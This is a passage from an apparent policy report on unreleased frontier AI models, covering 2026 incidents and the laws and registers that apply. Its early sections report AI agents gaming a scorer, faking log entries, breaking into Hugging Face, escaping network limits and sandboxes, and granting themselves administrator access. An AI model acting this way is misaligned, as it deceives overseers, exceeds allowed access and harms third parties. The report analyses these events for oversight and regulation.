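| Period | April to July 2026 | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all data from 7 July on |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| Tampering with records | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see | About 7 percent of the records contained faked entries, all apparently small tests |
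| Impossible tasks | 198 of 898, or 22 percent, never solved | 30 to 40 percent, by the test creators' estimate |
| Security failures and repairs | Covered | Out of scope |

The outside account of the agents' motive is more convincing. According to OpenAI's own summary, most of the agents already had the flag, so they did not need to steal it. The figures for impossible tasks may differ because they rest on different definitions. The higher figure covers tasks that an agent cannot solve through the intended weakness, and some of those could have another solution.

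The disagreement about tampering is more serious. OpenAI relies on records of what agents did and thought to supervise them, and it says that no attempt it observed altered the logs its monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 of the records OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different copy, but neither side explains the discrepancy. Both agree that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers. The same methods could still mislead a person who relied on those records.

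The outside investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which left out the early warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own cluster in July. The investigators could not run the prototype because OpenAI had already locked it away. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

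OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an outlier, produced by impossible tasks, long hours of work and messages between agents. These elements were not unusual individually, though their combination may have been. OpenAI's review found that the cheating grew during training, and several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that models had been making unauthorised message boards since at least May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test on 19 July in which another internal model from the same family as Astra found access material left by earlier agents and used it to make itself an administrator. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

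### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI tightened its controls after July, and on 20 September an agent got past them during a training run. The agent's task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post using a stored copy of the web (Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It had no permission to use the live internet. When its searches failed, it guessed that the question came from a public test and looked for the answer there. It then found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

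The agent did little damage. After one test question worked, it sent 18 more. An alert followed within 15 minutes. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

Detection was much better than in the spring, when agents used the internet for weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening, but OpenAI was slow to stop the run. In August it had said that staff handling its most serious alerts should pause an activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, the response took about five times as long as it allowed.

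OpenAI had also written a safety case for the run, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the run was safe enough to go ahead. The argument depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring catching any attempt that succeeded, but the model could reach the internet. OpenAI says the training already penalised this kind of behaviour, but the penalty did not prevent it. The company decided not to resume training that model.

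### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. The summer pause lasted two weeks and followed both the Hugging Face incident and the first signs of Astra's hacking ability. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety concerns. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

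OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that immediately after the incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then allowed each kind of work to resume separately.

In the broader autumn pause, which followed the September incident, OpenAI stopped all training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. During the pause it set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It says the agents found no easy way to reach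 the internet while evading its monitors.

Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

These pauses show that a developer can halt a running model when it decides to and can tolerate the disruption. They don't show that 11 days or two weeks was long enough, because the developer itself decided when to stop and when the repairs were sufficient. A pause also doesn't protect a model's weights from theft. The July prototype, which did the most damage, is now idle, but its weights still exist in restricted storage.

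### Undisclosed speeding-up of AI research

A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, but only by running it, usually in many copies at once. The company's best model writes code and runs experiments that help produce a better model, which then does the same work faster. Outsiders who judge progress by the models they can buy will underestimate how far the company has got, and governments may then prepare for the wrong level of ability. Faster development also leaves safety researchers less time to study each model before the next arrives.

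By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday, according to figures the company published (Fortune, 2026). By its own measures, OpenAI had also met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. Anthropic's figures for Model 2, the internal model that substitutes for researchers better than Mythos 5 does, also suggest that AI is taking on research work.

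Agent-workdays measure effort, not results. Three agents checking one another's mistakes might add little, and one good idea from an agent could save months. These figures show that AI does a large share of the work, but not how much sooner the next model will arrive. But OpenAI gave "rapid progress in our internal research" as one reason for strengthening safeguards in August, so the company itself treats such progress as a source of risk.

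There is much weaker evidence that secrecy has made the speedup more harmful. Both companies chose to publish these numbers, and a company that kept quiet would leave little for outsiders to find. OpenAI has not always been forthcoming about its agents. Fortune reports that it came out in early September that a group of them had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

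A model can still influence research after it is stopped, because it may already have written code or produced training data for its successors. Wijk and colleagues did not have permission to examine whether the July prototype would have contributed to OpenAI's products in this way.

### Sudden release into an unprepared world

Even an idle model creates a danger, because schools, banks and software companies go on preparing for the weaker models they know about. The harm comes only when the developer releases the stronger model, a thief publishes it, or a competitor sells something equally capable.

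METR gives the example of an image generator that can produce a convincing photograph of any scene. People who know such a model exists can be suspicious of photographs, but if its developer keeps that ability quiet, the public is easier to fool when someone gains access to the model. Public knowledge of what a model can do therefore helps people prepare, even when few of them can use it.

There are more recent examples of developers trying to prevent this harm than of the harm itself. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI announced Astra's hacking ability almost four weeks before releasing the model. Hugging Face came closest to being an unprepared victim when agents with abilities few people knew about attacked it without warning. But Hugging Face cut them off within days, before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

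Withholding a model for a time can also be useful if the developer shares what it learns. While testing OpenAI's defences in the autumn, the company's agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

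### What withholding a model prevents

Even granting all this, one could argue that withholding a dangerous model prevents the most likely harm, misuse by the public. A company can vet and watch its employees, who number in the thousands at most, whereas a popular product has millions of users, some of them criminals. If anyone could have directed the July prototype at a target they chose, the damage would probably have been far worse than one break-in by agents trying to pass a test.

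Withholding a model from release protects against public misuse, but only temporarily. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI expects that advanced hacking ability will not stay with a few American companies for long. The months that defenders gain are useful only if they know what is coming and have the means to prepare.

Withholding a model also does little to prevent harms that begin inside the company. No rule about release, whether a ban or a requirement for government approval before sale, would have stopped the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, and GPT-5.6 Sol, though already public, joined the attack from inside OpenAI's test environment, without its usual filters. The September incident happened during training, and the long-running model that posted to GitHub was in internal use.

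A rule requiring more testing before release could have made the July attack more likely, because the attack happened during the kind of test such rules call for. Measuring a model's full hacking ability means running it without some of its safeguards. This risk is a reason to require secure testing conditions rather than less testing, because OpenAI would have known far less about these models without the tests.

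Theft and insider misuse are possible for as long as the company keeps the weights, whatever the release rules. Strict rules could worsen the risk that the company speeds up its research without disclosing it, if they kept models in internal use for longer. Only the danger of sudden release depends directly on the release rules. Requiring public notice or gradual access would give people time to prepare, while simply delaying release would widen the gap between what the company has and what everyone else expects.

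## Which laws cover a model that is never released?

Most legal duties on frontier AI begin when a developer offers a model to someone else. The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) also regulate some earlier activity, mainly a developer's internal use of its own models. Very few of their rules apply to a model that is stored but not used.

A hypothetical example shows how the laws differ. A developer finishes training a model on 1 February 2027 and never releases it. The training took slightly more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), the threshold above which the three state laws apply. The company earned more than $500 million in 2026, did part of the work in each of the three states and already sells other models in Europe. It may use the new model for its own research, as Anthropic does with Model 2, or it may store the weights unused.

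The year matters because the rules are new. If the developer had finished on 1 February 2026, only the EU and California would have had rules in force. The New York law and most of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, and the rest of the Illinois law a year later.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model together with the software that makes it usable. Duties on general-purpose models begin with "placing on the market", while duties on systems can also begin with "putting into service", which, as Kwon and Casper point out, includes supplying a system "for own use". This seems to cover internal use of a system, but the article on the Act's scope mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market.

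Recital 97 of the Act's preamble may close this gap. It treats a company's own model as placed on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Engineers normally connect an internal model to tools and company data before they use it, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in internal use.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a narrower test. Internal use counts as placing a model on the market if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that screens job applicants for the developer's Dublin office would probably meet the test. A model that writes training code for the developer's next product is a harder case. The product depends on the code, but the company could argue that its engineers could have written it without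 the model.

The Act also has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that this protects, for example, a model built to study safety, but not one that speeds up work on a commercial product. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, and they read it as covering work on a model before anyone uses it. On that reading, a finished model that is doing useful work is not exempt, which seems right. But a developer could reply that the work is itself research on the next model, which has not reached the market.

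Matteo Pistillo's legal commentary, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, still described whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that is never released as an open question in May 2026. The European Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Location may also matter, because Pistillo finds that the Act might apply if the model's users are based in the EU or if people use its output there. A developer whose staff ran the model and used its results only in California would have the best case for being outside the Act.

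If the Act covers the model in the example, its developer has substantial duties. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do harm on the scale of the whole Union. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The model in the example was trained with 10^26 FLOP, so it passed the threshold a tenth of the way through training, and the developer knew beforehand how large the run would be. The deadline therefore fell well before 1 February. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect both the weights and the machines that hold them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to meet these duties.

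Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which spells out their duties. Signatories agree to assess risks through a model's whole life, and Kwon and Casper note that signatories must report serious incidents even if they never release the model. Pistillo adds that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But signatories must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For internal models, Kwon and Casper expect the office to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures. This does not fit well with their argument from Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due for internal models as well.

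A developer that only stores a model neither puts it into service nor places it on the market. The only duty that might still apply is to notify the Commission, which describes this duty in two ways. In one answer it applies to companies "developing" a model with systemic risk, and in another to models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that never meant to sell the model could reasonably not notify, because the Commission defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market. A developer that trained the model for sale and then shelved it should already have notified the Commission during training. So whether the Commission learns of a stored model depends on what the developer intended when it trained the model, which outsiders can't check.

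### California

California's rules on frontier models have been in force since 1 January 2026, the date that Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives for the current text. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party to use, change, copy or combine with other software. Giving third parties access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count. By the time it deploys a model, a developer must publish a transparency report that covers, among other things, the model's intended uses and restrictions. The developer in the example never deploys its model, so it never has to publish this report.

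The definition seems to cover a limited release. The members of Project Glasswing are third parties, and Anthropic gave them Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, which goes beyond evaluating the model. If Mythos Preview was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic probably had to publish a report on it even though the public could not buy it. The law may therefore have required at least part of the 244-page model card, which looked voluntary.

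SB 53 covers internal use through separate duties on large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers.

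Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model acting in a particular way, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

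If the developer in the example uses the model for research, the model should appear in one of these summaries. A company that filed on 31 January would next file at the end of April, so the state might hear nothing for three months. Even then, the state might learn little, because the law does not list what a summary must contain and only the office's authorised staff may read it.

Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, and theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied the stored model in the example on 1 March, the developer would have nothing to report until someone was hurt or the damage became catastrophic.

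It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, even if the prototype was large enough to count as a frontier model. Nobody was hurt, but the definition of a reportable incident also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk and does not occur in a test designed to bring it out. The agents did try to fool an automated scorer, and the test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception. Lawyers could disagree about whether the scorer was a form of monitoring. Outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the state keeps such reports out of its public records.

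Because of the revenue threshold, a laboratory that sells nothing may have no duty to publish a framework or report on internal use, however capable its models are. Safe Superintelligence, which intends to keep its models in-house until it reaches its goal, may be in this position. It would still have to report critical incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers. New York and Illinois have adopted the same threshold.

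### New York

An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, posted on the State Senate's website, would have treated internal use as deployment. It defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to third parties, with exceptions for training or developing the model itself and for evaluating it or other models. It had no exception for using the model to build a different one, so the developer in the example would have deployed its model on the day its researchers started to rely on it.

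New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits "use" from the definition and otherwise follows California closely. In late October, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still listed 1 January 2027 as the act's effective date.

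The framework must cover the same topics as California's, including unreleased weights. Developers send their summaries every three months to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and need the office's agreement to use a different schedule. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Fines for large developers rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The office may also add reporting requirements by rule, a power that California's law does not give its own office.

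The act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. That list does not include storing a model, so the act would not apply to a copy of the weights that a company kept in a Buffalo data centre after training the model entirely in Texas.

Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, large developers must also file a statement and pay a share of the office's costs before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. It does not have to list the company's models, although the office may ask for more information. The company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

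The developer in the example would need to file before it continued training in January 2027. If it didn't, it would owe $1,000 a day plus its unpaid share of the costs. A year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Act has the same size and revenue thresholds as the other two laws and almost the same definition of "deploy". From 1 January 2027, large developers must register with the state's emergency management agency, renew the registration every year and send the agency a summary on internal use every three months. Incident reports are due within 72 hours and go to both the agency and the state's attorney general.

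Illinois's duty to have a safety framework begins on 1 January 2028, so for the first eleven months after the developer in the example finishes its model, the state does not require it to describe how it protects unreleased weights.

From the same date, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the sections on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries. Wilson Sonsini calls this a first for a US state AI law. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

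Lawmakers seem to have written parts of the law with released models in mind. A company must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The law doesn't specify how long a company must keep the report if it never deploys its only frontier model.

### If the developer only stores the model

| | The developer uses the model for research | The developer only stores the model |
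|---|---|---|
| EU | Disputed. If the Act applies: notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | At most notification, depending on whether the developer meant to sell the model |
| California | Framework, three-monthly summaries, incident reports | Protection of weights under the framework, incident reports |
| New York | As in California, plus registration of the company | As in California, plus registration, because the company trained the model there |
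| Illinois | Registration, summaries and incident reports in 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Registration and incident reports in 2027; protection of weights and audit from 2028 |

Some laws apply even to a model that is only stored, because a large developer has to protect its unreleased weights in the way its framework describes. California can already fine a company that does not follow its own framework, and New York will be able to from January. All three states also include "storage" in their definitions of catastrophic risk, alongside development, use and deployment, so a company that knowingly made a false public claim that a stored model was harmless could break the ban on false statements.

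These are standing duties, however, and storing another model does not add to them. The developer in the example already has a framework for its other models and does not have to change it. The framework must explain how the company assesses whether a model is dangerous, but the laws require a review of that assessment only when the company decides to deploy the model or use it extensively. A company that puts a model straight into storage makes neither decision and files nothing about that model in any of the three states. The authorities could therefore fine the company for careless storage, but they would have no obvious way of learning that it had stored anything.

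The New York and Illinois laws do not apply to governments that keep their own models, because both define a developer as a nongovernmental person or organization.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper examined the rules as of January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. Their account of New York's law already reflects the amendments, including registration and the narrower definition of "deploy". They found gaps in the laws' scope, the timing of checks and the information regulators receive.

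Kwon and Casper object that the California and New York laws never define "extensively", so a company could use a model every day and claim that it was not using it extensively. Illinois has since copied the phrase, also without a definition. The missing definition matters less than they suggest, because the word affects only the review that a company carries out before it starts using a model heavily. The duties to manage the risks of internal use and to send summaries apply to any amount of internal use. The revenue threshold and the dispute over the EU's Act leave larger gaps.

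Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to clarify the scope. Duties could depend on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. They could instead begin once the company has used a certain amount of computing to run the model. Regulators could check computing use more easily, but it may be a poor guide to danger. Either approach would leave out a model that nobody runs.

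Most of the checks come at fixed dates, but an internal model can change every day and may never have a fixed version. The laws require each company to explain in its framework when it considers a model "substantially modified", but this definition only determines when a deployed model needs a new transparency report. The Code of Practice handles changes better because it calls for reassessment when a model gains new tools or more computing power, though the company judges whether the change is important.

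The attack on Hugging Face supports this criticism, because it was over within days. A quarterly summary could only have described it afterwards, and the Illinois audit will be slower still. Because any periodic report would be too slow for such events, the narrow definition of a reportable incident is the more serious weakness. Under a rule that covered thefts of weights and break-ins that injure no one, regulators would learn of these incidents within days.

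The third gap is that regulators can't see which internal models exist. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let the Department of Energy demand a company's code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know which company to ask. The bill also bans deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a model used only inside the company.

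Few companies can afford to train such models, so regulators probably know who most of them are. Knowing which models to ask about is harder. Registration in New York, and now in Illinois, identifies companies but not models. California has no registration.

The Illinois audit is the biggest change since Kwon and Casper wrote. They found no independent check on what companies tell the authorities in any of the American laws they studied. From 2028, an outside auditor in Illinois will be able to compare a company's documents with its conduct. However, the auditor will judge compliance, and the law does not require a list of the company's models. Illinois and California, unlike New York, also protect employees who report serious dangers. These special protections cover only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who came across an undeclared model would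 have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

Kwon and Casper think the gaps persist partly because research and use are hard to separate, and partly because companies have legitimate secrets to protect. They point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines inspect confidential material without publishing it. But those regulators had years to build up secure premises and expert staff, while the state offices that receive the AI summaries are only starting.

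### Federal action in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, and federal action so far mostly concerns release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for some developers to share models with the government before public release, so that it can assess national security and cybersecurity risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The developer in the example plans no release, so it has no occasion to take part. The White House accord that companies signed in September is also voluntary.

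In the same month as the order, US export controls temporarily removed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public access. This was a much stronger measure than the order and showed that the government can act against a model already on sale. Export controls restrict the transfer of technology to other countries and to foreign nationals, so they do little about a model that stays in its developer's American data centre. They can still affect internal use, because letting a foreign employee work with controlled technology can count as an export.

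Three bills were pending in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would do about a model that never comes out:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A company that never released its model would never need this approval.
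- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its effect on unreleased models would depend largely on how the new regulator used its powers to evaluate and block them.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn about models long before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which would seem to include an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

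Of the three measures, the SAFE AI Act would do the most to address internal use. None of them has a rule specifically for stored models, according to Transformer. Still, evaluators working inside a company would be more likely to find such a model than an office that waits for summaries would be.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, shows what a federal version of the state laws might look like. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte published it in mid-2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum compares it with the three state laws. Large developers would report confidentially on catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, and licensed auditors would check them every six months. An incident could be reportable even if it caused no harm, so the theft of a stored model might count. But the draft would not require developers to register. It would also exempt companies with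 revenue of $50 million or less from the frontier rules, including incident reporting, so a laboratory with no products could have no duties under it.

The draft would also suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while leaving laws on the release and use of AI products in force. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the California, New York and Illinois laws to be the most affected. Their rules on unreleased weights and internal research seem more likely to be suspended than their rules on transparency reports, because they cover what a developer does before anyone else has the model. Congress could therefore suspend the only state rules that apply to the model in the example. The draft's federal duties would replace many of these rules, but not the registration requirement.

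### China

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers the main public chatbots.

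The measures expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The developer in the example would therefore have no obligations under them, whether it used its model for research or stored it. A Chinese company can keep a model internal indefinitely and has to file it under these rules only when it wants the public to use it.

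## What should a register of unreleased models record?

The American state laws require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models, but not to list them. New York's registration covers only companies. A register of models, compiled by a public body from developers' declarations, would fill this gap. Its usefulness would depend on what counts as one model, when a developer has to declare it and what the entry contains. Developers might still leave models out, and only inspection could find those.

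### Earlier designs

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) is an early proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 would confidentially tell the government each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would keep the weights. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, and a developer that filed deceptive information would at least lose its registration.

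The proposal doesn't specify when a developer must register, so it could cover models that no outsider ever uses. But its main penalty is losing the right to deploy a model, which takes nothing away from a developer that only wants to keep the model in storage.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the idea in much more detail in *AI Model Registries* (2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis. Their entry would also cover computing, hardware, security measures and the results of any tests the developer had run. Developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, so a model they never deployed would never enter the register.

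They chose this point while accepting that a model can do harm earlier, for example by escaping control during testing or through a leak of its weights. They also note that American regulators register drugs before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture. But they think that information filed early would be less reliable, that developers would resent registering experiments they never meant to release, and that public access greatly increases the number of people who could misuse a model. In the long term, they want governments to have insight into models during development too.

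Enforcement under the proposed registries is also designed for released models. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, which gives its developer a reason to comply. An unreleased model has no customers, so only the proposed fines would give its developer a reason to register it.

The United States briefly required companies to report on powerful AI models whether or not they had released them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The reports had to cover training activities and plans, safety test results, who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the companies protected them.

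The department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September, it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would have to notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. A company with no further runs would confirm this for seven quarters and then stop reporting. A developer that shelved its only large model could therefore have stopped reporting in less than two years while still holding the weights.

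In November 2024, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal. President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duty before outsiders could judge how well it worked. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order among 78 revoked actions and gives no reason specific to AI.

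### What counts as one entry

A register could have an entry for each training run, each checkpoint or each finished variant. NTIA, a US government agency that studied open model weights, counts pre-trained weights, intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned weights all as model weights. A register that listed each of them separately would soon be unmanageable. A developer that saved a checkpoint every six hours during a three-month run would have about 360 entries before post-training began.

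A register that counted only training runs would be short, but it would hide important differences between models. For example, a released model and its helpful-only version can come from the same run. Model families also grow over time. McKernon and colleagues note that GPT-3 was a group of eight models when OpenAI announced it, and that by 2024 at least fifty models could be called GPT-3.

Their solution is to register families of models. A new version needs a full entry only if it exceeds the best earlier member by, say, 20 percent in size, training compute, training data or a dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer adds only its name. This keeps the burden low, but it suits products better than stockpiles. Removing a model's refusal training doesn't change its size and barely changes the compute and data used to train it, so a helpful-only version could be registered by name alone.

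On Anthropic's test of how well models can substitute for researchers, Model 2 beat the best earlier Mythos score by about 15 percent in relative terms. If the register treated these models as one family, even a gain this large would not by itself require a full entry.

It would be better for a register of unreleased models to have one entry for each pre-training run, with a separate line for every finished version and any checkpoint that staff use for work. The developer could declare the remaining checkpoints as a group, giving their number and location.

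Even this would take developers some work. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the burden of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company has to build an inventory of them. The Commerce Department estimated that its rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total and expected it to cover at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. A register with a line for each version would take longer, but a company needs much of this inventory anyway, for example to find related models after an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI identified one checkpoint related to its prototype six days after it had shut down the others.

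### What triggers an entry

The simplest trigger is the amount of computing used in training, because a developer knows the rough amount before training starts. McKernon and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, with alternative thresholds of 10^14 tokens of training data or 10^12 parameters active at a time. They suggest a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on data about dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons or hacking, and for models shown to make harm in those areas easier.

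Such thresholds need regular revision. Even Kimi K3 has only about a tenth as many active parameters as the proposed threshold. Compute thresholds also miss small models that were distilled from strong ones and may still be dangerous.

Tested capability is closer to what regulators care about. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, the June 2026 order calls for classified tests of cyber ability to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". But if test results were the only trigger for registration, developers would have a reason not to test, because a company that stored a trained model untested would have nothing to declare.

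A third possibility is to wait until staff start using the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) recommends a risk report whenever a developer puts a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use. For Mythos Preview, the paper dates internal use to 24 February 2026, when an early version became available inside Anthropic, six weeks before the public announcement. This trigger works well for models in use but would never apply to an idle model.

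The triggers work best together. If training passes a computing threshold, the developer should open an entry when training ends, whatever its plans for the model. Any finished model that a developer makes from a registered one, by fine-tuning or distillation, should get its own line, however little computing it took. The developer should update the entry when it first uses the model internally. McKernon and colleagues' worry about unreliable early information matters less if the first filing is short and the developer can add test results later.

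### Identifying the file with a hash

McKernon and colleagues would give each version a unique name, but a company can move a name from one file to another. A cryptographic hash ties the entry to one particular file. A hash function such as SHA-256 reads the whole file and computes a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same number, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Nobody can work back from the hash to the weights either, so a developer can submit the hash without revealing the model.

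Suppose a developer declares a 2-terabyte model and records its hash in the register. A year later, an inspector computes the hash of the file on the developer's drive, which takes about half an hour at one gigabyte per second. If the hashes match, the file is identical to the one the developer declared. The inspector needs a trusted computer, because a dishonest developer could program its own machine to display the expected hash.

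Even if the hash matches, the developer could still have undeclared models or another copy of this one in a different building. The hash also does not show what the model can do, how it was trained, or which model the developer's servers are running.

A file whose hash does not match the register may still contain a registered model. Rounding the weights so that they take up fewer bits gives the file a new hash, although the model behaves almost as before. To comply, a developer would have to file a hash for each format it stores. A developer that wanted to hide a secret copy could change a single weight, and the copy's hash would no longer match the register.

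### What the entry should say about the model

Charnock and colleagues list 15 things that developers should disclose about models in internal use. Only some of these could apply to an idle model.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | What an idle model could fill |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on tests of AI research ability; share of the company's internal computing; how its abilities differ from those of public models | Relation to public models; scores and comparisons from earlier tests. Its share of computing is zero |
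| Usage | Tasks; how long it works without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Nothing, because it does no work |
| Safeguards | Monitoring and other controls; how the company has tried to defeat them; scores on tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor the model | Scores from earlier tests |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules for staff; which behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond; how it reviews its practices; who has access | Forbidden uses and who has access. The other items describe the company or a running model |

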